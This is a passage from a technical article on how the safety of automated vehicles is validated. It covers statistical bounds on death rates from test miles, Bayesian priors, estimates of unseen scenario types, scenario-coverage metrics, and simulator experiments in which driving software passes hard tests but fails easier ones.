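The 3/n formula assumes constant risk per mile, independent events, unchanged software and a stable operational profile. A growing robotaxi service violates all four assumptions to some extent.

A constant rate is an average over easy and hard miles. Suppose a developer has driven 250 million miles on motorways and 25 million in cities, all without a death. For the total, the upper limit is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the same as the human rate. For the city miles alone, it is 12. If the service then expands mainly in cities, the average will depend more on city miles, for which the evidence is weaker.

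The vehicle starts with no miles in a new city. After 10 million death-free miles there, the limit based on that city alone is 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. To claim anything better, the developer must argue that the new city resembles the old ones in the ways that affect safety. Applying a reliability figure from one place to another would require a measure of how demanding each environment is for the software, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure this.

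Results from different vehicles are not independent when one cause affects many of them. If a hundred cars drive through the same snowstorm with the same software, they gather many miles but not a hundred separate tests of snow. A faulty software release may likewise cause every car that receives it to start misreading the same road sign on the same day.

Strictly, each release resets n to zero. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month and receives a monthly update can never bring the upper limit on any one version's death rate below 30 per 100 million miles. This limit is too pessimistic if the update changed only a small part of the vehicle's behaviour, but nobody can assume that it did. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do any amount of harm, and that only long failure-free running seems to give confidence in a fix.

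Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) give one argument for still counting miles driven with earlier software in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. A simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle, might keep the overall failure rate roughly steady while the learned driving software changes. They call this a first approximation, because new driving software will produce different failures for the subsystem to catch. Developers also replay recorded sensor data through each new version. Betschinske and colleagues accept that a validated replay can replace a new test drive when only the software has changed. If the developer moves or replaces a sensor, the old recordings no longer show what the vehicle would have sensed.

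The operational profile changes with the seasons, roadworks and the way other drivers treat the vehicle. Test drives also differ from normal service if a trained operator sits behind the wheel. When the operator takes over, the developer has to work out afterwards whether the vehicle would otherwise have crashed. A "failure-free" record from supervised driving therefore depends partly on these judgements.

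### Adding what engineers already know

The 3/n formula uses only the failure-free miles, but developers usually know something about a vehicle before it reaches the road, from design reviews, simulation and earlier vehicle models. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. Before the test, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them as the miles accumulate.

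When there are very few failures, the result can depend heavily on the prior. If the assessor treats all rates as equally likely, the limit is again 3/n. With Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice for people who claim no prior knowledge, it is about 1.9/n. Switching from the first prior to the second would cut the 275 million miles to about 176 million with no new evidence about the vehicle.

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid this. The assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with it. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply to automated vehicles, the assessor gives a probability θ that the vehicle meets an engineering goal ε, such as a death rate 100 times lower than human drivers'. The assessor also gives the lowest physically possible rate, which is above zero because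 tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect.

Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the death rate is below p. If nobody has died in the test, the least favourable prior gives the vehicle a probability θ of only just meeting the goal and a probability 1 − θ of only just exceeding p. The distance needed is then

n = ln[19(1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. With p equal to the human rate and ε 100 times lower, the formula gives these distances:

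| Prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The last row shows why fewer test miles are needed. Someone who is already 95% sure that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers needs no test miles to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe, but they do need to justify that prior.

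Confidence of 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all of its n previous uses. If we start out knowing nothing about how often the method succeeds, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so reaching 90% requires eight successes in eight uses on comparable products. If success means a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, confirming just one success by driving would take 27 billion miles without a death.

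A single death also raises the requirement in the 90% case from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, if the lowest possible rate is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. Under the least favourable prior, a vehicle that meets its goal is then so close to perfect that a death would be extremely unlikely, so a death is strong evidence that the vehicle doesn't meet its goal. The result depends on the lower limit, which assessors can only estimate roughly. The method makes this dependence visible but can't improve the estimate.

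The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. A log might show four failures in 50,000 decisions without recording which kind they were. They found that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also cite methods for carrying evidence across a software change, but some of these assume that the change was an improvement, which itself needs evidence.

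### Estimating what nobody has seen

None of these limits on the failure rate says how often the vehicle will meet something new. A different calculation does. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter belongs to a new type is

types seen exactly once / total encounters

Suppose a fleet logs 20,000 unusual encounters, and analysts sort them into 600 types, 50 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual encounter is of a new type is 50 / 20,000, or one in 400. This is the share of logged encounters that would have been of a new type if they had come last, because only 50 have a type that appears nowhere else in the log.

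This figure measures only how often new types appear, but the log also contains some evidence about how dangerous they are. Each of the 600 types was new once, so if the vehicle handled all 600 first encounters safely, the 3/n formula puts an upper limit of 0.5% on its failure rate with new types. Multiplying that limit by the rate of new types gives at most about one encounter in 80,000 that is both new and badly handled. The true rate could easily be higher, because many of the 600 are common types that developers had probably prepared for, whereas the next new type is likely to be rare.

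The estimate also depends on how analysts define a type. If they log "object in the road", a ladder and a mattress count as the same type, while a finer classification counts each as a new type. Like the other calculations, the estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same profile as past ones.

Betschinske and colleagues mention a related method, by Hauer and colleagues, for calculating the chance that a scenario type of a given frequency has not yet appeared. In the simplest case, a type that makes up one in 20,000 encounters has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 20,000 encounters. One type this rare hardly matters by itself, but there could be thousands of them.

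Koopman bases an argument about heavy tails on that possibility. Although developers fix each surprise after it happens, new ones may keep appearing if the distribution of surprises has a heavy tail, meaning that a very large number of very rare types together account for much of the total.

Imagine two vehicles that each meet a surprise every 10,000 miles. The first's surprises come from ten types, each occurring once per 100,000 miles. If developers fix every type perfectly the first time it appears, the rate of surprises will fall by about 95% within 300,000 miles. The second's surprises come from 100,000 types, each occurring once per billion miles. In 300,000 miles, developers will see 30 of them, and fixing these will lower the rate by 0.03%. After 10 million miles and about a thousand fixes, the rate will be down by 1%.

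The Good-Turing estimate can help tell the two vehicles apart. Nearly every type in the second vehicle's log will have appeared only once, while the first vehicle's log will soon consist of repeats, provided it also records types that developers have already fixed.

Many faults in ordinary software rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite an IBM researcher's study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. In their 2025 work on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier report by the same researcher and put the share above 60%. They conclude that a test method that finds many of these faults may improve safety less than one that finds a few common ones.

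Real driving may be less difficult than the example with 100,000 types. One fix can cover many types, as when training on fallen ladders also helps with fallen wardrobes, and a vehicle that slows down for anything unfamiliar can get through many surprises unharmed. But Koopman and Wagner warn that situations that look almost the same to people may be quite different for a machine learning system. They recommend feeding the system corrupted or invalid data, which in their experience often finds defects that extensive field testing missed.

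### A test distance for emergency braking

For some functions, test driving is practical. One is the emergency brake in ISO 21448's example, which must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues give the formula for the test distance:

τ = −ln(α) × B

Here τ is the distance to drive without unintended braking, B is the average distance between rear-end collisions, and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is not good enough.

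In round numbers for illustration, 120,000 rear-end collisions a year in 600 billion kilometres of traffic is one collision per 5 million kilometres. The test drive must then cover 5.5 million kilometres at the 67% confidence used in the standard, 15 million at 95%, and 23 million at 99%. A safety factor of two would double each figure. All of these distances are much shorter than the 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) for deaths.

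If the brake triggers needlessly even once, the system fails the test. The developer must change the system if the fault is serious enough, and then restart the test from zero. The developer cannot extend the test instead, because each extension gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

Developers can shorten the test because most unintended braking causes no collision. If only 2% of such events did, one event per 100,000 kilometres would be acceptable, and 300,000 kilometres without one would be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the system meets that limit. The conclusion then depends on the 2%, which has to come from other evidence, such as how closely drivers follow and how fast they react.

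Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt assessed ten such ways of reducing test driving. The supplier Continental funded the work. They concluded that none could fully replace field testing and that each had gaps or other substantial shortcomings. They call their ratings subjective but give specific reasons for them.

Sequential testing lets testers check results as they arrive and stop early, but at 99% confidence it needs less distance than a fixed-distance test only if it rejects good systems more than about 92% of the time. Choosing hazardous routes produces more failures per kilometre, but testers must then correct for the unusual mix of routes, a technique called importance sampling. The review found no one who had done this for road tests.

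Extreme value analysis looks more promising. It fits a curve to near misses, which are much more common than collisions, and extrapolates from them to the collision rate. In some studies its estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required far less driving, though they depended strongly on how the researchers measured a near miss. The method would also fail to account for a hazard that gives no warning. For example, a vehicle that mistakes floodwater for wet asphalt may drive into a flood without having had any near misses with one.

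Scenario-based testing replaces random miles with chosen situations, and according to the review, it is likely to shape future validation. But the review found no accepted threshold for how much of the scenario space the tests must cover. Developers would probably still need road data to check the coverage.

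## What scenario coverage measures and what it leaves out

Scenario-based testing starts from a catalogue of the types of scenario that the vehicle should be able to handle. Testers turn each entry into concrete test cases, run them in a simulator or on a track, and report how much of the catalogue they have covered. Coverage of 100% means that they have tested every type in the catalogue, but the people who wrote it may have left some types out.

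### Building a catalogue

Crash records are an obvious source of scenarios for a catalogue. Researchers sort crashes by how the road users came into conflict, for example by a turn across oncoming traffic, and each class can become an entry. SHRP2, an American research programme that recorded ordinary drivers in their cars, produced one such classification with 95 types of conflict. Lists like this concentrate on what goes wrong for human drivers, but an ADS can fail in different ways. It doesn't fall asleep, for example, but it might react wrongly to a lorry carrying traffic lights.

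Driving logs add situations from ordinary traffic. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, used more than 40,000 km of driving filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as if it were the automated one, and software searched its surroundings for ten categories of scenario. The software recorded a cut-in, for instance, whenever another vehicle changed lane and became the one directly ahead. The search found over 200,000 scenarios, but only 2,992 were cut-ins and 819 were merges into an occupied lane. Examples of rare categories accumulate slowly, and the search cannot find situations that the drones did not film.

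Experts can add situations they have imagined but never seen. Software can also generate scenarios by combining settings systematically, or by searching for the settings in which the vehicle performs worst. *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) uses both recorded data and systematic combination, because the two complement each other in revealing hazards.

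### From a catalogue to a percentage

To calculate coverage of a continuous parameter, testers first divide its range into bins. Take the cut-in with gaps of 5 to 40 metres, speeds of 60 to 120 km/h and speed ratios of 0.6 to 1.0. Bins of 5 metres, 10 km/h and 0.1 give 7 × 6 × 4 = 168 cells, where a cell is one combination of a gap bin, a speed bin and a ratio bin. If testers run seven well-chosen cut-ins, their coverage depends on what they count:

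| What the testers count | Total | Covered by seven tests | Tests needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bins | 17 | 17 (100%) | 7 |
| Pairs of bins | 94 | 21 (22%) | 42 |
| Cells | 168 | 7 (4%) | 168 |

According to *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), at least one published method of calculating ODD coverage considers each parameter separately. Such a method can show full coverage even if no test combined a short gap with a high speed. *WM-Cov* (2026) instead takes a weighted average of single-parameter and pairwise coverage, because failures often come from interactions between context and road users' behaviour. With equal weights, the seven cut-ins would score about 60%.

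The width of the bins matters just as much. Halving every bin's width gives 1,344 cells, and coverage by the same seven tests falls from 4% to 0.5%, although the vehicle hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues give this arbitrariness as one reason coverage criteria lack credibility.

Testers can also count elements of the operational design domain (ODD), such as types of road and road user. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates scenario generators from 0.1 to 1 on six equally weighted aspects. A generator rated 1 on five aspects and 0.1 on vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, would still score 85 out of 100.

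Covering a cell doesn't show that the vehicle is safe throughout it. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent tests needed to estimate the success rate within one cell:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate falls outside it. For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, each cell needs 738 tests, or about 124,000 for all 168 cells. If every test passes, 60 tests per cell are enough to put the failure rate below 5% by the 3/n formula. A single pass only rules out failure rates above 95%.

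Anyone who counts a cell as settled after one passed test therefore assumes that the software behaves in much the same way throughout the cell. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) builds a similar assumption into its calculations, which treat a test case as less likely to fail if it is easier or if the vehicle has passed more of the neighbouring cases. Only experiments can show whether driving software behaves this regularly.

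### Ten billion cases and 121 tests

Ten parameters with ten values each allow 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, concrete scenarios. At one per second, a simulator would need 317 years to run them all.

Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests, because a single test of ten parameters contains 45 pairs. There are 45 × 100 = 4,500 pairs to cover. At least 100 tests are necessary, since any two parameters have 100 combinations of values between them, and 121 are enough. One way to construct them is to give each test its own combination of two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 10. Parameter number m then takes the value

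a + m × b, keeping only the remainder after division by 11

Because 11 is prime, every pair of remainders for any two parameters occurs in exactly one of the 121 tests. The remainders run from 0 to 10, which is one more value than each parameter has, so testers replace each 10 with any other value.

These tests leave out most combinations of three or more values. Ten parameters have 120,000 three-way combinations, and 121 tests can contain at most 14,520 of them, or 12%. If an ADS fails only when a short gap, dense fog and a sharp bend occur together, a pairwise test set will probably miss the failure. Covering all three-way combinations takes at least 1,000 tests, and all six-way combinations at least a million.

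How much this matters depends on how many conditions a typical failure requires. The US standards institute NIST reports in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that one or two parameters caused most of the software failures it studied, and that all or nearly all involved no more than six. In a NASA database application, for example, 67% of failures depended on a single value, 93% on at most two and 98% on at most three. NIST concludes that covering all combinations of four to six parameter values can be "effectively exhaustive", though this doesn't guarantee that every defect will be found.

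This pattern may not hold for driving software. The argument works best for inputs that take a few separate values, but gaps, speeds and light levels are continuous, and a camera image has millions of pixels. The argument also applies only to parameters on the testers' list, which may omit water depth.

### Covering the domain and covering the data

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp separate two questions about coverage that are often confused. The first is whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD, and the second is whether they cover everything relevant in the driving data they came from. A catalogue can do well on one and badly on the other.

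To answer the question about the ODD, they attach tags to scenarios, such as "truck" or "vehicle at left". They then check whether each combination of a tag and a scenario category has at least n examples:

coverage = average of min(n, N) / n over all combinations

where N is the number of examples found. The motorway recordings gave 18 × 10 = 180 combinations, and the rarest had 12 examples, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. But all 18 tags described vehicles: their type, position, relative speed and manoeuvres. None described the weather, so the figure contains no information about rain or fog.

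To assess their data, de Gelder and colleagues use several measures, one of which is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. Their ten categories covered about 75%. In the remaining quarter, there were either no other vehicles around the ego vehicle or none whose behaviour matched a category. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise coverage to 100% without any new recordings or tests. They point out that two broad categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also achieve 100%.

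This measure is still useful, because the missing 25% told them where to look. But it can't reveal what the recordings lack.

The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues cites an earlier proposal that a good coverage metric should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. Both properties help testers decide when to stop. However, a metric can only have them if somebody sets a finite list of situations in advance. No finite list can cover an open domain, so the metric leaves out any situation that isn't listed.

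International standards make the lists more uniform. ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing an ODD, ISO 34504 provides tags for categorising scenarios, and ISO 34505:2025 covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them. These shared terms and procedures make two developers' figures easier to compare. Developers must still decide which tags matter and how many examples of each are enough. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp left the task of finding suitable thresholds to future research.

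### One developer's method

The American company Nuro measures coverage in recordings from its own automated vehicles. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Nuro developed with Stanford University. The method uses sensor data, such as sudden braking or a short distance to another road user, to select scenes of 5 to 15 seconds in which something interesting happened. It then labels each scene with any of 68 SHRP2 conflict types it contains.

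A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one scene, so labelling all 90,000 by hand would take at least 15,000 hours. The researchers started with labels for 10,000 scenes, mostly from an automated tool that experts had designed. They used 8,000 of these to train a large model that reads images and text, and the large model labelled the other 80,000 scenes. They then trained a small model, SCOUT, to reproduce those labels from data that the vehicle's perception system had already computed. SCOUT takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the large model.

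On 2,000 test scenes, 82% of the conflicts SCOUT reported were correct, and it found 79% of those present, averaged over the conflict types. The reference labels were mostly automated, so these figures partly measure agreement between automated systems. Errors matter most for rare conflicts. If SCOUT wrongly reported a conflict type in one scene out of 1,000, it would report 90 examples of a type that never occurred.

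The 68 types also leave out loss of traction, because the researchers used only conflicts from the groups that involve other traffic, and the full SHRP2 list puts it in a group for single vehicles. A vehicle that skidded on a flooded road with nobody nearby would therefore not count as any of the 68.

Once developers know about a gap, they can try to fill it. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a scene that Nuro generated from a written description for this purpose.

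### Why coverage is not risk

Zhao and colleagues argue that the remaining risk is still unknown even after an ADS has passed every test in a catalogue with 100% coverage. They measure this risk by the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), θ, which is the chance that the ADS fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. Coverage doesn't show how often each scenario occurs or whether the vehicle would fail in the scenarios that testers skipped.

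To compare catalogue tests with random driving, they borrow a model from research on software testing. A failure region is the set of scenarios in which a particular fault makes the system fail. In the simplest version, the ADS has one fault, and its failure region lies within a single logical scenario. If any test reveals the fault, developers fix it perfectly. The catalogue gives each of its n logical scenarios an equal share of the t tests, and within each one the testers draw cases as they would occur on the road. The chances of missing the fault are then

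random driving: (1 − q)ᵗ

catalogue: (1 − q/s)^(t/n)

Here q is the pfs and s is the share of driving that belongs to the faulty type, so q/s is the failure rate within that type.

Take a pfs of 1 in 10,000, a catalogue of 100 logical scenarios and 10,000 tests. Each type gets 100 tests, and the results depend on how common the faulty type is:

| Faulty type's share of driving | Failure rate within the type | Chance that the catalogue misses the fault | Chance that random driving misses it |
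|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Any, but not in the catalogue | varies | 1 | 0.37 |

If the faulty type makes up 0.1% of driving, 10,000 scenarios of random driving would include it only about ten times, so the catalogue's 100 tests are much better. If it makes up 10%, random driving would include it about 1,000 times, while the catalogue still tests it only 100 times and uses most of its tests on types with no fault. The two methods are equally good at 1%, where each tests the faulty type about 100 times.

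In every row, the testers can report that they covered all 100 logical scenarios with 100 tests each. The vehicle also starts with the same probability of failure in each row, but the chance that the fault goes undetected ranges from almost zero to certainty. The coverage figure alone is not enough to tell which row applies.

Testers can improve on these odds by choosing difficult cases. Suppose a fault, such as a tendency to misjudge distances at dusk, affects many types of scenario. Chosen tests will find it sooner than random driving if each has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability that 10,000 tests all miss the fault is only 0.00005. But testers who don't know what the fault is can't be sure their difficult cases will trigger it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. They offer the model as a proof of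 concept, and real repairs are often less perfect than it assumes.

Calculating risk from a catalogue requires knowing how often each scenario occurs, as well as test results. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies each scenario's frequency by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then adds up the products over the whole ODD. Driving logs can supply the frequencies, but estimates become unreliable as the number of parameters grows. The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues notes that researchers therefore often assume that parameters are independent. If fog is present in 1% of driving and the car ahead brakes hard in 1%, independence implies that they occur together in 0.01% of driving. If drivers brake hard more often in fog, the true figure is higher.

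### Deciding when coverage is enough

Since coverage doesn't indicate the level of risk, developers need another way to decide when they have tested enough scenarios. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving, each from a different company, in six countries. None reported an established method for judging when scenario coverage is sufficient.

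Instead, they described a mixture of criteria. Some used coverage and performance measures to decide whether to test more, and one compared results with requirements set before testing. Two relied partly on engineering experience when the boundary was unclear. Two others said time and resources affected how much they tested. One company released its software in stages, with a mileage target for each.

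One interviewee also warned that scenarios generated by optimisation or AI may not resemble real driving. A team could therefore raise its coverage by adding situations that never occur. The interviewees could enlarge a catalogue in several ways, such as by adding road data and generated scenarios, but they had no reliable way to tell when it was complete.

Nine interviews can't establish what the whole industry does. The researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through their contacts, and each person described their company's practice without showing internal documents. None of the interviewees was based in the United States, where Waymo and Nuro are headquartered. Still, the finding agrees with the research literature, which has no accepted threshold either.

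### What coverage is good for

Coverage is more useful for finding faults than for measuring risk. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that builds scenarios from categories such as weather, manoeuvre and type of junction. After each scenario, it calculates which new one would cover the most untested combinations without including any that the tester has excluded. After a drive in dry weather, for example, the next test might be a U-turn in rain at a T-junction. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that the tool found many failures in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Developers can fix each failure, but a count of failures doesn't show how often they would occur on the road.

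Measuring coverage can also reveal gaps in a large set of tests. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) compared 17,000 real scenes from six American cities with 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. They represented each scene as a network of road users, with links such as "follows" or "drives in the opposite direction", and searched it for 18 common patterns. One was a cut-out at an intersection, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and may reveal another in front of it. This pattern appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple car-following was more common in the simulated scenes (42.3%) than in the real ones (31.8%).

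The comparison also showed gaps within patterns. In one common pattern, a car ahead and another in a neighbouring lane, the simulator had few neighbouring cars travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. Developers can correct such gaps by simulating more of these cases. The comparison can't detect a pattern that is missing from both datasets or from the list of 18. Together, the 18 patterns covered only 62% of the road users in the scenes.

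A catalogue also lets an outside engineer check which fog scenarios the developer ran, repeat them and dispute the choice of bins, which is much harder with a claim based on general experience. Developers can rerun the whole catalogue after every software update, whereas road miles with the new version start again from zero. These advantages help explain why regulators ask for evidence of coverage in their approval rules.

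An open catalogue gives developers an incentive to tune their software to it. Weissensteiner and Stettinger reject fixed, predefined tests for automated vehicles because developers would optimise for them, much as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS crash-tested. Assessors can reduce this problem by publishing the types of scenario and drawing new parameter values for each round of testing. Developers then have to prepare for the whole range of each parameter.

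## Experiments in which driving software passes a hard test and fails an easier one

Testers who generalise from a hard cut-in to easier ones, or from one passed test to a whole cell of a catalogue, assume that driving software behaves consistently. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, using eight openly available driving programs, which they call autopilots.

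In their terms, an autopilot is rational if passing a critical test means that it also passes less critical tests of the same kind. This applies monotonicity, which mostly holds in crash tests, to driving decisions. An autopilot is determinate if, whenever it completes a manoeuvre safely, it would also do so when started from any state along the way. A vehicle braking to a stop from 108 km/h passes through 99 km/h, so if a determinate autopilot passed the test from 108, testers would not need to repeat it from 99.

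### Merging ahead of another car

In the basic test, the vehicle has to join or cross a road where other traffic has priority. Another car is approaching on that road, and a stationary car is on the test vehicle's route, past the point where the two routes meet. The test vehicle can wait or go. If it goes, it must reach the meeting point before the approaching car and then stop before hitting the stationary one.

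Suppose the test vehicle is x metres from the meeting point and travelling at speed v. Waiting is safe if

B(v) ≤ x

where B(v) is the distance it needs to stop from speed v. Going is safe if

T ≤ a / L and B(V) ≤ f

*T* is the time the vehicle needs to reach the meeting point while accelerating, and *V* is its speed on arrival. The approaching car starts *a* metres from the meeting point and drives at the speed limit *L*, while the stationary car is *f* metres beyond the meeting point. The researchers work out each autopilot's braking and acceleration beforehand, in some cases by moving an obstacle further away until the vehicle stops in time.

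The group introduced the method a year earlier in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to four autopilots. That version has an extra condition for merges. The approaching car must also have room to brake, because it ends up behind the test vehicle.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which an autopilot called InterFuser starts 1.9 metres before the merge at 4 m/s and needs just under 0.4 seconds to get there. The approaching car, at 5 m/s, covers 1.9 metres in that time and needs another 2.3 metres to stop, so a gap of 4.2 metres is enough in theory.

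The test vehicle starts with enough room to stop and wait, so every test has at least one safe solution and a collision counts as a software failure. Many simulator tests don't guarantee a safe solution. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 collisions from one automated test generator. The analysis attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles.

### Ranking tests by difficulty

Test A is at least as hard as test B if every response that is safe in A is also safe in B. A test becomes easier if the approaching car starts further away or the stationary car is further down the road, because any safe way of merging remains safe. If one distance grows while the other shrinks, the two tests can't be ranked this way.

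The hardest test in which the vehicle can still go has the smallest safe values of both distances. A rational autopilot that passes this test will pass every test in which both distances are at least as large.

Very easy tests are also of little use, because a vehicle can pass them without responding to other traffic. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and can collide only if both are within 5 metres of it at once. If their distances from the merge differ by more than 10 metres, they will miss each other even if the software never looks for other traffic. Li and colleagues therefore discard tests that the vehicle could pass without changing speed.

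### Results for eight autopilots

Apollo, Autoware, and the built-in autopilots of the Carla and LGSVL simulators are modular, with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four autopilots, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser, and LMDrive, are end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data into a path or directly into steering and acceleration. LMDrive uses a large language model that also accepts images.

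The tests covered merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. Five of the eight autopilots failed some tests after passing harder ones:

| Autopilot | Design | Manoeuvre | Unsafe failures after passing a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | modular | lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | end-to-end | merge | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | end-to-end | lane change | 3.8% |
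| Transfuser | end-to-end | merge | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | end-to-end | merge | 4.9% |
| MILE | end-to-end | traffic lights | 7.3% |

The end-to-end and modular designs differ more than the table shows, because some autopilots could not perform a manoeuvre at all. MILE, for example, never changed lanes, so it could not pass a hard lane change and fail an easier one. Leaving out the combinations of autopilot and manoeuvre that failed from every starting state, the end-to-end systems passed a hard test and failed an easier one in five of ten combinations, and the modular systems did so in one of fourteen.

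That doesn't make the modular autopilots safer overall, since Li and colleagues found comparable total failure rates for the two designs. Most failures of either kind occurred near the boundary between waiting and going, typically because the vehicle set off when it should have waited. At yield-sign crossings, these boundary failures made up 47.5% to 71.5% of tests for every autopilot except LMDrive, which failed in other ways. Worst-case testing is good at finding such failures because it concentrates on the boundary, but it is much less likely to find a failure on an easy test.

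Apollo also showed a version of the same irregularity that was safe in these tests but can hold up traffic. In 12.7% of merge tests, it waited although it had room to go.

### What happened in the easier tests

The simulator can produce slightly different sensor data for the same situation, so the researchers ran each test of the end-to-end autopilots five times. One InterFuser test had four different outcomes in five runs, so some "harder passes" may have been luck.

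MILE's 7.3%, the highest figure in the table, may be an example. The vehicle started from rest at a light that had just turned yellow and had to clear the junction before the side road got a green light. It succeeded in all five runs with the stationary car 200 metres beyond the junction, but was too slow in 11 of the 40 runs with that car 240 to 520 metres away. Those 11 runs, out of 150 in all, account for the 7.3%. None of the 11 ended in a collision.

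MILE's top speed is 6.5 m/s, and it can stop from 5 m/s in under 3 metres, so a car 200 metres away should not affect it. It was also too slow in 9 of 20 runs with the car 40 to 160 metres away. Its average failure rate at distances from 40 metres up was 31%. If that rate applied at each of the 13 distances, about two of them would show five passes by chance, and two did. The results therefore fit an autopilot that is equally unreliable at all these distances, rather than one that handles hard tests better than easy ones.

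Chance can't plausibly explain Transfuser's results. The software started from rest at a merge with the approaching car 15 metres away. With the stationary car 400 metres down the road, all five runs were safe. At 440 metres all five ended in a collision, and at 480 metres all five were safe again. The pattern was the same with the approaching car 25 metres away.

In these runs the test vehicle merged successfully, but the approaching car, which Transfuser was also driving, then failed to follow it safely and ran into it. The cause was probably some feature of the place where the cars had to stop, such as the shape of the road or how it appeared in the camera images. Moving the stationary car changes these features as well as the available room, but the difficulty ranking is based only on the room. A test can therefore be easier in terms of speeds and distances but harder for the software's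 perception.

InterFuser is the clearest example of driving software that passes a hard test and fails an easier one. It passed 140 of 150 runs in which a light turned yellow just as the test began. When the researchers then gave it an ordinary red light, it drove through. Li and colleagues suspect that it did well in the yellow-light tests because it was ignoring red lights altogether. On longer simulated routes, it usually stopped for red lights, but in the middle of the road instead of at the junction.

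Other changes that should make no difference altered the outcome too. LMDrive merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge. When the researchers added another car 10 metres behind that one, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car did not reduce the space LMDrive had used before. Li and colleagues had earlier found that rotating the same arrangement of vehicles on the map could turn a pass into a failure.

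### Starting halfway through a manoeuvre

Determinacy is easiest to see in braking. At a constant deceleration b, a vehicle that starts at speed v₀ has the following speed after x metres:

v = √(v₀² − 2bx)

A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² takes 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s. It slows to 27.5 m/s after 12 metres and needs another 63 to stop, the same distance as if it had started braking at 27.5 m/s, so one test from the higher speed would cover all the lower ones.

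Of the eight autopilots, only LGSVL's braked like this. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to brake when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it passed through that speed after starting at 30 m/s, and Autoware needed 22.1 metres more. None of the eight was determinate when accelerating.

Some of the extra braking distance is unavoidable, because a vehicle that slows through 27.5 m/s is already braking, while one that starts at that speed must first detect the obstacle and build up brake force. The European Commission's formula for avoidable collisions allows the equivalent of 0.25 seconds for this, or about 7 metres at 27.5 m/s. A delay of 0.95 seconds would account for all of Apollo's extra 26 metres, so the difference could come from braking later rather than braking differently. In either case, the test from 30 m/s doesn't show how much room the vehicle needs if an obstacle appears when it is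 travelling at 27.5 m/s.

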